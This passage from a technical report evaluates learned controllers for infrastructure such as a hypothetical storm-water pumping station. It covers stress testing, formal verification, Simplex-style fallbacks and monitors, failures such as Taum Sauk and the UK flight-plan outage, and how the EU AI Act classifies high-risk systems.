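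The program was trying to cause collisions, so the 18% is not an estimate of risk. In nearly 6 million simulated encounters, the probability of a near collision was 0.017% with a later version of ACAS X and 0.022% with the older system. Engineers can use those figures to rank the two systems within the simulation. The search also shows how the remaining collisions happen, which engineers can use to change the design.

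Differential adaptive stress testing, an extension in the same paper, is particularly useful for comparing controllers. It runs two simulations from the same random seeds and rewards the program when the first controller fails and the second doesn't. At the pumping station, engineers could search for storms that flood the district under the learned controller but not under the current rules, then search for the reverse. If they found five storms of the first kind and three of the second, they still wouldn't know which controller is safer, because one of the three could be far more common than all five together. After retraining, engineers can run the same search on the old and new versions, which can reveal a new fault before activation.

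### Emergencies on simulated power grids

Grid engineers often test a fixed list of emergencies instead of searching for new ones. *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (2026) tests a learned controller, combined with a safety layer, against the loss of each of the 20 most heavily loaded lines and each of the 20 largest generators. Both the learned controller and a PID controller held the grid's frequency at 60 hertz after every generator loss. But the program that calculates power flows failed to find a solution for 19 of the 20 line losses.

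The solver failed in 19 of the 40 simulated emergencies, which the paper attributes to the grid model and the solver itself, not the controller. That may be correct, but the paper also describes these runs as heading for voltage collapse, and a solver can fail because the grid has no workable operating point left. The test therefore provides no evidence about those 19 emergencies, which may be the worst ones. In the other 21, the learned controller and PID did equally well on frequency, so the test provides no basis for ranking them either. The paper leaves delayed and corrupted measurements to future work.

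The choice of emergencies is more convincing when it draws on records. *Data-Calibrated Climate Outage Stress Testing for Joint Power-Communication Networks* (2026) bases the size of its simulated failures on American outage records for 2015 to 2023. It clusters the failures geographically because one storm can damage both power lines and the communication equipment that operators rely on. The study involves no learned controller, but failures at the pumping station can be linked in the same way. If a power cut and a lost level signal each occur in one severe storm out of 100, treating them as independent puts the combination at one in 10,000. If half of the power cuts also cause the signal loss, the combination occurs in one storm out of 200. Importance sampling and adaptive stress testing would both repeat that error if their probability model assumed independence.

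### What a proof covers

Formal verification replaces tests on sampled storms with a mathematical argument that covers all storms within stated bounds. It can prove that a plant run by a learned controller, starting from any state in a specified set, will not reach an unsafe state within a specified time. The proof assumes a particular model of the plant and limits on the disturbances. It needs no probabilities and covers every failure mode possible under those assumptions.

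The usual method is reachability analysis, which follows a whole set of states at once. At the pumping station, it could go like this:

1. Engineers state the starting set, here a level between 3.0 and 3.2 metres, and an inflow between 200 and 350 litres a second.
2. A program bounds the network's output over that set. Suppose the network requests 240 litres a second at 3.0 metres, rising steadily to 320 at 3.2.
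3. The program pushes the set through the plant model for one five-minute step. An imbalance of 100 litres a second moves the level by 15 centimetres, so the worst combinations put the new level between 2.82 and 3.37 metres.
4. The program checks that the new set stays below 4.0 metres.
5. It repeats the calculation from the new set until the stated time is over.

The new set is wider than necessary because it combines the highest level, 3.2 metres, with the lowest pump flow, 240 litres a second, a pairing the network never produces. The true range is 2.94 to 3.25 metres. Overestimating is safe, since the true level stays below 4.0 metres if the wider set does. But the excess can grow at every step, and if the set reaches 4.0 metres, the result doesn't show whether the controller is unsafe or the calculation is too rough. Splitting the starting set in half and calculating each half separately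 narrows the range to between 2.88 and 3.31 metres. Better programs also track how the network's output depends on the level.

Engineers can also prove safety without a time limit if they can find a set of safe states from which every possible next state is also in the set. A plant that starts in such a set never leaves it. At the station, this proof requires an upper bound on inflow that the pumps can handle indefinitely.

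### The size of problems that tools can solve

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four verification tools on 12 control problems, none of them from water, power or process control. The networks have at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. The table gives the time three of the tools took to complete a proof on some of the harder problems.

| Problem | State variables | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
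|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor drone | 12 | 5 seconds | 33 seconds | 58 minutes | no proof |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 6 seconds | 412 seconds | 135 seconds | no proof |
| Same robot, robust training | 4 | 6 seconds | 2.3 seconds | 22 seconds | 7.6 seconds |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 seconds | no proof | no result | no proof |

CROWN-Reach had to split the drone's starting set into 1,024 parts. JuliaReach completed a proof for the drone only after shrinking each starting range to a hundredth of its width. The docking problem has few variables, but its speed limit depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. No tool has proved that the controller stays within this limit, although it looks safe in simulations.

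Unlike the other robot controller, the robust one was trained on whole sets of uncertain states. CORA then needed about 2 seconds to check it, compared with nearly 7 minutes for the other. An operator who wants a proof should therefore ask for it before training begins.

By these measures, a proof looks feasible for a single pumping station. A neural network like the one for Alcântara is well within these sizes, and the tank's level is one variable. The drone proof covers 50 control steps. At five minutes a step, that would be more than four hours, which is long enough for many storms. But the network's forecast inputs would add variables, and pumps that switch on and off make the plant model harder to analyse. A regional water network is a much larger problem.

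Tools can handle far larger networks if they leave out the plant, a distinction that *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) also draws. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on networks with up to 138 million parameters, including some for power systems. The winning tool solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, by proof or counterexample. Such a tool could prove that the station's network requests at least 300 litres a second whenever the level is above 3.6 metres. That proof would be useful, but it wouldn't establish that the tank stays below 4.0 metres, which also depends on the inflow and the pumps.

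Proof tools can be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect or unsupported answer from the winning tool and 94 from the tool in fourth place. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a result very close to a limit may not hold when the network runs. Engineers can reduce both risks by running two independent tools and proving a slightly stricter limit than they need.

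### The model is not the plant

The main objection to both approaches is that they establish results only for the model. Sasaki and colleagues report an example with an inverted pendulum. Three tools proved that a learned controller meets its specification if it updates its output every 0.05 seconds. A fourth tool modelled the same pendulum and network with continuous updating, and the controller failed the specification.

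Real plants differ from their models by much more than that. *AI-Driven Stabilization in Power Grids through Controlling Line Admittances* (2026) reports that a reinforcement-learning controller reduced frequency fluctuations by 53% on average on a simplified version of the British grid, but acknowledges that the controller has not yet been fully validated with existing dispatch systems. A proof about that simplified grid would have the same limitation. Estimated probabilities also depend on the weather model. If extreme rain is three times as common as the model assumes, floods may be three times as common as estimated, and the 10% error doesn't allow for that.

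Engineers can account for model error in both methods. In a proof, they widen the set of possible water levels at every step by the largest error they expect. If the tank model is off by at most 1 centimetre per five-minute step, the error can add up to 12 centimetres over an hour when nothing corrects it, and the widened set must still stay below 4.0 metres. In a simulation, they can repeat the runs with weaker pumps, heavier rain and slower sensors. If the learned controller causes fewer floods than the current rules under all of these variations, the ranking doesn't depend on one exact model.

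This reply depends on the error bound, and measuring that bound raises the problem of rare events again. A year contains about 105,000 five-minute steps. Even if the error stayed below 1 centimetre in all of them and errors were independent, the zero-failure bound would allow about three larger errors a year. Large errors are also most likely in severe storms, for which there are few measurements.

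Engineers can check some parts of the model without waiting for a storm. On a dry day, they can let the tank fill to 3.6 metres, start all three pumps and measure the flow. This leaves the extreme inflow untested, but it replaces one of the largest assumptions with a measurement. The test takes an afternoon, whereas building up a clean service record that covers the same condition might take decades.

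A simulated failure is often more informative than a simulated success because engineers can check it individually. Some failures are errors in the simulator, which a search program can exploit just as a training program can. Others don't depend much on the plant model. If a search finds that the learned controller switches off every pump when the level signal freezes at 2.1 metres during heavy rain, engineers can feed the same signals to the real controller and see whether it makes the same request. If it does, they have found a fault, even if the simulated tank was inaccurate.

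A clean result can support the prior confidence that conservative Bayesian inference requires, which shortens the clean record the operator needs. But no formula converts a million simulated storms or a four-hour proof into 90% confidence about a real station. Assessors have to judge how well the model represents the plant under the conditions that matter, and another assessor may reasonably reach 60%.

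## What does a conventional fallback add?

Simulation and proof can uncover some of a learned controller's dangerous faults before activation, but the operator has to assume that others remain. A conventional fallback can keep such a fault from flooding the district. In the Simplex architecture, a monitor watches the plant while the learned controller runs it. The monitor switches to a simpler, trusted controller before the plant reaches a state from which the simpler controller could not recover it. Simplex is one form of runtime assurance, the practice of checking a controller's outputs during operation and overriding them when necessary.

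*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presented Simplex as a way for factories to upgrade control software without stopping production. The standard protection against computer failure was to run copies of a program on several computers and follow the majority. But copies share every design error. Voting also hinders upgrades, because the old version outvotes the new one until most of the computers run it, and then a bug in the new version brings the system down. Simplex allows controllers to behave differently as long as they meet the same safety requirements. Sha and colleagues demonstrated it on an inverted pendulum and invited the audience to insert bugs into the control software while it ran. They report that the changes could improve control but not degrade it.

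The fallback doesn't have to do everything the learned controller does. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) requires only that it be a sufficiently simple and verified way to keep or restore safety. At the pumping station, it is acceptable for the current rules to waste electricity for a few hours as long as they keep the water below 4.0 metres.

### Monitor, takeover and return

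*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, which satisfy every safety limit, from recoverable states, from which the fallback can keep the plant safe indefinitely. At the pumping station, every level up to 4.0 metres is admissible. The recoverable levels depend on the worst storm that engineers plan for. Suppose the three pumps together move 400 litres a second, and the storm brings 467 litres a second for half an hour. Even with every pump running, the water in the tank rises by 2 centimetres a minute, or 60 centimetres in all. The fallback can therefore prevent a flood only if it takes over at 3.4 metres or lower.

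The monitor has to switch earlier than that, because the water keeps rising while it reacts. With all pumps off in the same storm, the water rises 14 centimetres a minute. A monitor that checked only every five minutes could miss a rise of 70 centimetres, so it would have to switch at 2.7 metres. One that checks every ten seconds needs an allowance of about 2 centimetres, plus 7 for pumps that take half a minute to start and 5 for error in the level sensor, so it has to switch at about 3.25 metres.

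*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers have to design the switching rule for each plant. A fixed level has a drawback here, because the learned controller saves energy by keeping the tank fuller, and the monitor would interrupt it at 3.25 metres even in dry weather. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) describe an alternative. At every step, the monitor calculates the state that the learned controller's request would lead to, then simulates the fallback from there. It lets the request through only if the simulated plant stays within its limits and ends in a state that engineers already know to be safe.

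On a dry day, such a monitor could allow 3.5 metres. Safety would then depend on the rain forecast, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that a longer simulated recovery is more sensitive to errors. A sensible compromise would be to simulate the recovery but also set a maximum level that no forecast can raise.

The fallback has to take over in the middle of a storm. Sha and colleagues note that a new controller without information about the plant's current state may cause unwanted swings when it comes online. In a planned upgrade, they let it run with its output unused until the output settles, much like shadow mode. There is no time for this in an emergency takeover, so the current rules should run in the background all the time.

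The operator also needs a rule for returning control to the learned controller. If it resumes as soon as the level drops below 3.25 metres, the water may soon rise past that level again, and the pumps will wear as control passes back and forth. Hobbs and colleagues describe "latched" systems, which stay with the fallback until a separate release condition holds. At the station, that condition could be that the water has stayed below 2.8 metres for half an hour and an engineer has approved the switch. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) adds a deadline for recovery, which makes sense where a second cloudburst may follow the first.

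A fallback that is too complex to prove safe in advance can still be used if it is checked during operation, as Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. If the fallback is MPC, for example, the monitor checks each plan from MPC and stores the latest safe one. When MPC fails to find a new safe plan, the plant follows the stored one. The proof is then about the monitor instead of the fallback, but it still relies on the model of the tank.

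### How the evidence changes

With a fallback in place, a fault in the learned controller causes a flood only if the monitor or the fallback fails too. Call a situation a dangerous demand if it would end in a flood without a takeover. If the learned controller causes d dangerous demands a year, and the monitor or fallback fails on each with probability q, the expected number of floods a year is

f = d · q

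With one demand a month and one failure in 1,000 demands, f is 12 × 0.001 = 0.012 per year, or about one flood every 83 years.

By the zero-failure bound, the operator needs about 3,000 failure-free demands for 95% confidence that q is at most 1 in 1,000. Waiting for the learned controller to cause them would take 250 years, as long as it would take to support a rate of at most one flood in 83 years directly from a record without floods. But engineers can create demands on the fallback themselves. On a test rig that connects the real monitor and fallback to a simulated tank, they can run 3,000 takeovers of 20 minutes each in six weeks.

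The tests have to resemble real demands. If a tenth of real demands arise in severe storms and the tests include none of these, q could be as high as 10% despite 3,000 successes. The rig also leaves out the pumps. To test the whole chain, engineers can let the tank fill on a dry day, override the learned controller's output with a request for no pumping, and see whether the monitor reacts. Three hundred such tests without a failure would support a failure probability of at most 1 in 100 in dry weather.

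The demand rate is also uncertain. If the operator counts 12 dangerous demands in the first year, the 95% upper limit on the long-run rate is 19.4 a year, which shortens the 83 years to about 51.

A case from aviation shows that an automatic takeover can work in a real emergency. Hobbs, a US Air Force researcher, and colleagues describe the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which F-16 fighters have carried since 2014. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The unverified controller was a human, but the monitor and takeover follow the same principle as they would with a machine-learning controller.

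One rescue doesn't establish a failure rate. Hobbs and colleagues mention a reliability of 98% but don't define it. If it means that one recovery in 50 fails, an equally reliable fallback at the pumping station would lead to a flood about every four years.

Hobbs and colleagues also write that engineers don't need to verify the safety mechanism again when the main controller changes. That would be a large benefit for controllers that engineers retrain often. But *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini, 2022) reports simulations of automated driving in which improving the learned controller could make the monitor less effective. A round of training could even make the vehicle less safe while making the controller safer on its own.

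For example, suppose the monitor misses only demands caused by one unusual sensor fault, which make up one demand in 1,000. Retraining removes 90% of the ordinary demands but doubles the number of unusual ones. Over 83 years, the number of demands that lead to floods rises from one to two, even though total demands fall from 1,000 to about 100 and make the learned controller look ten times safer.

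The two positions are compatible. A monitor that blocks every request leading out of the recoverable region works with any controller, as long as the monitor's sensors and model are accurate. Terrosi and colleagues studied a monitor that sometimes fails to detect hazards. Because no station has perfect sensors, engineers should repeat some takeover tests after each retraining, using demands that the new version actually causes.

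### Common causes of failure

A common-cause failure occurs when a single fault disables both the learned controller and its backup. Suppose one dangerous demand in 100 occurs because the level sensor freezes at a low reading, and the monitor uses the same sensor. The monitor then receives a safe reading and does not intervene. Even if it fails on only one in 1,000 of the other demands, the expected time between floods drops from 83 years to less than eight.

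A second sensor of the same make may freeze for the same reason as the first. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends different algorithms or different kinds of sensor to reduce shared failures. The monitor could combine a pressure sensor with an ultrasonic one. The monitor also needs its own computer, because if a shared operating system crashes, both the monitor and the fallback can stop. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) stresses that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the monitor and fallback both run correctly in every control cycle.

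Engineers can't duplicate the pumps so cheaply. With one of the three out of service, the planned storm raises the water in the tank by 6 centimetres a minute, or 1.8 metres in half an hour, and the highest recoverable level drops from 3.4 metres to 2.2. A monitor that still switches at 3.25 metres would then act far too late, so it should track how many pumps work. The float switch and the fallback use the same pumps, so the operator can't multiply their failure probabilities to get the chance that both fail.

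The closest real case to the pumping station is the Taum Sauk plant in Missouri, which involved no machine learning. The plant pumped water into a mountaintop reservoir, which overflowed on 14 December 2005. According to *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006), by the US energy regulator FERC, the conduit that held the level instruments had come loose, so the instruments read too low. The company had found the problem in October and set the pumps to stop two feet lower on the gauge, but this was not enough to prevent the overflow.

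Two backup sensors should have stopped the pumps, but they sat higher than the lowest point of the reservoir wall, so water would spill before it reached them. A software change also required both sensors to be wet before the pumps stopped. If each sensor fails independently on one demand in 100, a system that needs only one working sensor fails on one demand in 10,000, while a system that needs both fails on about one in 50. The flood broke a gap about 200 metres wide in the wall, and the reservoir emptied within 25 minutes. Courthouse News reports that the water injured a family of five and killed nobody.

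The Southeast Missourian reported that employees had readjusted the backup sensors to keep the plant running at full capacity. Operators face the same temptation wherever a controller saves money by keeping a tank fuller. The switching level should therefore stay fixed during a comparison, even if a candidate triggers too many takeovers.

Backup software can share a fault with the primary even when all the hardware works. On 28 August 2023, a flight plan containing two different waypoints with the same name reached the system that processes flight plans for UK airspace. NATS, the air traffic control company, reported that the primary system and its backup entered a fail-safe mode. The Stack reported that both failed in 20 seconds. The backup reacted just as the primary did, which is the weakness that Sha and colleagues described in replicated software.

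The system had processed more than 15 million flight plans over five years, according to the company's statement reprinted by British Aviation Group. If there were no failures in that period, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be one in 5 million plans. At 3 million plans a year, that limit would allow an average of one failure every 20 months.

### Keeping the fallback ready

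A fallback that rarely runs can break without anyone noticing. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* contrasts a constant failure probability per demand, which suits unchanging software, with the IEC 61508 average, which accounts for hardware faults, periodic tests and repairs. The difference matters for the pumping station because a relay that worked in 3,000 tests last year may have failed since.

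Suppose the relay that carries the fallback's commands to the pumps fails unnoticed at a rate of λ, once in 50 years. A flood follows if the next dangerous demand comes before the next test. With d demands a year at random times and a test every τ years, the expected number of floods a year from this fault is

λ · [ 1 − (1 − e^(−dτ)) / (dτ) ]

With one demand a month, this gives:

| Relay tested | Years between floods from this fault |
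|---|---|
| once a year | 55 |
| once a month | 136 |
| once a week | 467 |
| every second day | about 1,550 |

A yearly test hardly helps, because a real demand nearly always exposes a fault before the test does. The reliability handbook from SINTEF (2010), a Norwegian research institute, lists real demands as a form of testing, alongside self-tests and planned functional tests. Real demands do reveal faults, but at this station the streets flood on the first demand after a relay failure.

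An on/off trial can provide the frequent tests, so no separate ones are needed. Alternating daily between the learned controller and the current rules tests the relay every second day. Once the ranking is settled, a reduced schedule that runs the rules on one random day in ten still tests it about every ten days. This works only if the fallback is one of the controllers in the trial and uses the same relay in normal operation as in an emergency. In a trial of the learned controller against MPC, the current rules could go unused for a year.

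Scheduled changes of controller still don't test the monitor, because the calendar triggers them. They also usually happen at comfortable water levels. The rules may never have had to start three pumps at once at 3.25 metres, and doing so might trip the power supply. The operator should therefore repeat the dry-day takeover test every month.

Drills also keep staff in practice. BNN Bloomberg reports that after the UK flight-plan failure, an expert took 90 minutes to reach the control centre, and an engineer called in to help did not know the fault message. At the pumping station, a tank at 3.5 metres can flood the streets in 25 minutes, so the takeover itself can't depend on a person. The 35-day test at ENEOS gave staff no practice in taking over manually, because no one had to.

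### Does the ranking then concern only cost?

Controllers with a fallback good enough to guarantee safety can be compared on cost alone if the guarantee covers every hazard that the controller can cause, takeovers are rare, and their effects stay within the plant. If q, the probability that the fallback fails on demand, is 1 in 1,000, two controllers that each cause one dangerous demand in ten years would both lead to a flood about once in 10,000 years, so choosing the cheaper one is reasonable.

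It is wrong if one controller relies on the fallback much more than the other. With one dangerous demand a month, the same fallback allows a flood about once in 83 years, and a lower electricity bill can't make up for that. The operator should first decide how rare floods must be. If the standard is one in 1,000 years, then at the given q a controller can make at most one dangerous demand a year, and only candidates that meet this limit go on to the cost comparison.

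Frequent takeovers also change running costs. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) rates a monitor by the safety it adds, the hazard that remains and the availability lost. Suppose the learned controller uses 6% less energy than the current rules in normal operation, but the fallback, with every pump at full speed, uses 20% more than those rules. If the fallback pumps 10% of the water, the saving falls to 3.4%, and at about 23% it disappears. The trial should include the hours under fallback in the learned controller's results, since that controller's behaviour caused the takeovers.

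Unnecessary takeovers can also lead people to disable the protection. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the collision-avoidance system off. The system's designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions in its requirements. *Synergistic Simplex* describes a variant in which the safe controller passes information to the complex one to reduce unnecessary takeovers. This may help, but each new connection between the controllers is another way a single fault could affect both.

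Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller could meet the requirements, because the extra equipment adds cost and parts that can fail. At the pumping station, the retuned rules already achieve half of the learned controller's saving, so the other half must cover the cost of the monitor, the test rig and the drills.

A fallback can keep each plant safe and still disrupt the wider network. Suppose 34 pumping stations on one river use the same learned controller, and their shared forecast service fails during a storm. If every monitor switches to full pumping at once, the stations together release 13.6 cubic metres a second. Each tank may stay below 4.0 metres while the river overflows. Power plants that disconnect when their controllers fail pose a similar problem, because the grid may have enough reserve to replace a few of them but not all at once.

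NATS says that safety was maintained throughout the flight-plan failure. But staff had to process plans by hand, capacity dropped from 800 plans an hour to about 60, and The Stack counts more than 700,000 passengers with delayed or cancelled flights. Operators of a network of plants should therefore simulate simultaneous takeovers and include them in the ranking. They can also run different controller versions at different sites and stagger the pump starts, as long as each switching level allows for the delay.

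## What do laws and standards require?

The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on companies that build or use a learned controller that counts as "high-risk". Most other documents about machine learning in infrastructure, including the American ones described below, are advice or voluntary standards. None of them requires an operator to compare a learned controller with conventional ones at fixed intervals.

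### When a controller is high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. It may be a product, or the safety component of a product, that needs third-party assessment under certain EU product laws. Or its use may be listed in Annex III, which includes critical infrastructure. A controller that a water company runs at its own plant would normally come under Annex III.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply the Act. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the draft sets three conditions for critical infrastructure, and a system is high-risk only if it meets all of them:

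- its intended use is as a safety component
- it helps to manage or operate road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or a water, gas, heating or electricity supply
- the organisation using it is a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive.

The same controller can therefore be high-risk at one water company but not at another. A safety component has to protect the infrastructure directly, for example by detecting a dangerous situation, limiting harm or supervising another safety system. Systems that only improve efficiency or reduce costs don't qualify.

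The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page on its AI Act help site, gives examples:

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | monitoring traffic and adjusting the lights | analysing traffic flow without directly changing anything |
| Electricity | detecting anomalies to support decisions on load distribution or shutdown | forecasting demand to optimise the grid |
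| Water | sensing pressure in a monitoring system; predicting sewage overflow that affects drinking water | – |
| Gas | – | predicting when a pipeline needs maintenance |

Adjusting traffic lights is high-risk because it directly affects road safety. Forecasting demand on an electricity grid is not, because other systems handle the grid's core safety functions. Detecting anomalies on the grid is high-risk when it supports decisions about critical functions, but not when an operator checks the anomalies and uses them to "enrich the decision-making process". These two uses are harder to tell apart because one program could easily do both.

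The guidelines still appear to be a draft. The Commission published them for consultation on 19 May 2026, and the newsletter *Draft high risk guidelines* (EU AI Regulation Decoded, 2026) reports that adoption was due by the end of the year. In mid-November, Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still called them a draft. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

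### The pumping station under this test

The hypothetical storm-water station probably falls outside the high-risk category, for reasons largely unrelated to how dangerous its controller is. Annex III covers water supply, whereas the station removes rainwater. The Commission includes systems that predict sewage overflow where the overflow affects drinking water, but street flooding alone may not qualify. For the station to count as high-risk, its owner would also have to be a designated critical entity.

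If the owner is designated and an overflow would contaminate a drinking-water source, it is unclear whether an energy-saving controller is a safety component. Like the traffic-light system, it acts directly on equipment, and its actions affect whether people come to harm. But its main purpose is efficiency, and the float switch provides separate protection, much as other systems protect the grid in the forecasting example. The comparison with forecasting is imperfect because a forecast doesn't operate equipment, and the float switch can't recover storage capacity that the controller has already used.

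*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarified the definition of a safety component. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026), systems used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation are not safety components, but systems whose failure could endanger health and safety are. The station's controller seems to fit both descriptions, so the clarification does not settle its status.

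For products, the draft guidelines give a lot of weight to the consequences of failure. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. The software counts as a safety component because its failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or fire. But the article describes the provider's stated purpose as the primary test under Annex III, so this example may not apply to a pumping station.

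Recital 55 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 55*, adds another difficulty by describing safety components as "not necessary in order for the system to function". A station needs something to run its pumps, but it can function without the learned controller if it has a working fallback. Under a literal reading, adding a fallback therefore makes the controller more likely to count as a safety component. A court would probably avoid that result, but someone could still argue for it from the wording.

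The controller's intended purpose also depends on how the supplier's promotional material describes it. If a supplier advertised a drop in high-level alarms, like the one reported at Alcântara, as flood protection, it would struggle to maintain that the controller was only for saving energy. Under the draft guidelines, a disclaimer is not enough if the rest of the presentation promotes a high-risk use.

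The provider classifies its own system, under the supervision of national authorities. For a borderline controller, the provider should record its reasoning, including what the float switch can and can't prevent, and ask the authority if still in doubt.

### Duties that affect testing and comparison

Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) distinguishes between providers, which develop a system or have it developed, and deployers, which use it. A water company that trains its own controller is normally both. Most of the duties that affect testing fall on the provider:

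| Duty | What the provider must do | Baseline named? | Interval named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | identify and reduce risks, and test against metrics and thresholds set in advance | no | no, only "regular" review |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | reach an appropriate level, maintain it and state the accuracy in the instructions | no | no |
| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, under a written plan | no | no |
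| Substantial modification (Article 43) | repeat the conformity assessment | no | no, a change triggers it |

Before activation, these duties are close to good engineering practice. Article 9 requires the provider to set metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" before testing, but does not specify the numbers. One provider might accept flooding in 1 in 10,000 simulated storms and another in 1 in 1,000, and each would have to justify its choice for the system's intended purpose.

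Article 15 allows backup systems as a way to achieve robustness, so the fallback can count towards compliance. It also requires providers of systems that keep learning to address feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. At the station, a controller that always keeps the tank full will collect few records of what happens at lower levels, and retraining on its records could reinforce that behaviour.

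None of these duties requires the learned controller to be better than a conventional one. It could comply even if retuned rules used less energy and caused fewer high-water warnings. The provider of a controller in critical infrastructure also carries out its own conformity assessment, so no outside assessor will routinely ask why the operator didn't choose the rules.

A provider can still make re-ranking part of its monitoring plan. An on/off trial produces the performance data that Article 72 requires, as well as a comparison, which the Act does not require. The plan could specify the conventional candidates, a yearly comparison and the events that would trigger an earlier one. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) reports that the Commission must publish guidance on these plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027. The template could suggest intervals, but providers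 would not have to follow it, since the Omnibus dropped the planned mandatory template.

Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if they control the logs. This legal minimum is too short for a yearly comparison, because an operator who deletes logs after six months will lose the winter records before the following autumn.

### Retraining and changes of use

A substantial modification is a change that the original conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance, or one that alters the system's intended purpose. Under the draft guidelines, an operator who substantially modifies a supplier's high-risk system may take on the provider's duties. The same can happen if an operator buys a controller to save energy and later relies on it for flood protection. The original supplier must then share technical documents and known failure modes, unless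 it expressly ruled out turning the system into a high-risk one.

Under Article 43, a change to a system that keeps learning is not substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation for the first assessment. For the station, the provider could describe monthly retraining with the same inputs and network, fixed limits on the flow request, and a set of simulated storms that every version must pass. If engineers later let the tank fill to 3.5 metres instead of 3.2, that change would need its own legal assessment unless the documentation already covered it.

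Under this exception, the provider doesn't have to repeat the legal assessment every month, but there is still no evidence about the new version. The twelfth retrained controller may legally be the same system, but it is still a new candidate for ranking because nobody has seen it handle a storm.

Switching to another controller after a comparison raises fewer legal problems. If MPC wins, the learned controller returns to shadow mode unchanged. If engineers then give it a larger safety margin before the next comparison, they have modified it, and the provider needs to check whether the change was foreseen.

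### The amended dates

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. The duties for Annex III systems, including those in critical infrastructure, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The duties for systems covered by the listed product laws apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that these dates are fixed, regardless of when the technical standards are ready.

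The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the harmonised standards for the AI Act, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. Providers that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the duties it covers. By October 2026 only one such standard had appeared, EN 18286:2026. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), it covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires, so providers still have no harmonised standard for a controller's accuracy or robustness.

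High-risk systems already in service on the application date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, which may matter for municipal waterworks. A private operator who activates a high-risk controller in November 2027 could avoid the duties for years by not changing its design significantly. This gives operators a reason to keep an ageing controller when they should improve it. Retraining an older controller is also legally riskier, because the provider had no first assessment in which to announce the changes.

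### The objection to broad classification

Operators can object that a broad definition of "high-risk" would discourage tools that save energy and may reduce alarms. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026), an article for businesses, lists unnecessary cost and slower innovation among the results of classifying too many systems as high-risk. At the smaller pumping station, which has a €200,000 electricity bill, the learned controller saves a net €4,000 a year. If documentation, monitoring and legal advice cost more than that, the operator is better off keeping the current control rules.

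The objection is stronger because these duties mostly don't apply to conventional controllers. The Act doesn't cover systems that only carry out rules written by people, and it probably doesn't cover MPC with a model built by engineers either. Yet badly tuned rules can flood the same streets as a bad neural network. Stricter duties for the network have some justification, because engineers can analyse a short set of rules more easily, but a law that applies to only one candidate also affects which candidate is cheapest.

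For small plants, this objection is a serious argument for proportionate duties. It is weaker at the larger station, where compliance would have to cost more than €21,000 a year before MPC became more economical than the learned controller, and where the operator needs much of the testing and monitoring anyway. The draft guidelines already exclude tools that only optimise, so the objection mostly concerns controllers whose failure could hurt someone.

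Others worry that the category has become too narrow. The Omnibus moved machinery out of the part of the Act that applies directly. The official reason, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, was possible overlap with the EU's machinery regulation. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that the machinery regulation has no equivalent rules for AI, and that the Commission has until August 2028 to add them. It also warns that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude systems such as AI-supported emergency braking. Its example is a forklift that fails to recognise a person, where the system's purpose is plainly not efficiency. The pumping station's controller is harder to classify because the same decision saves energy and uses up flood storage.

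### Functional-safety standards and machine learning

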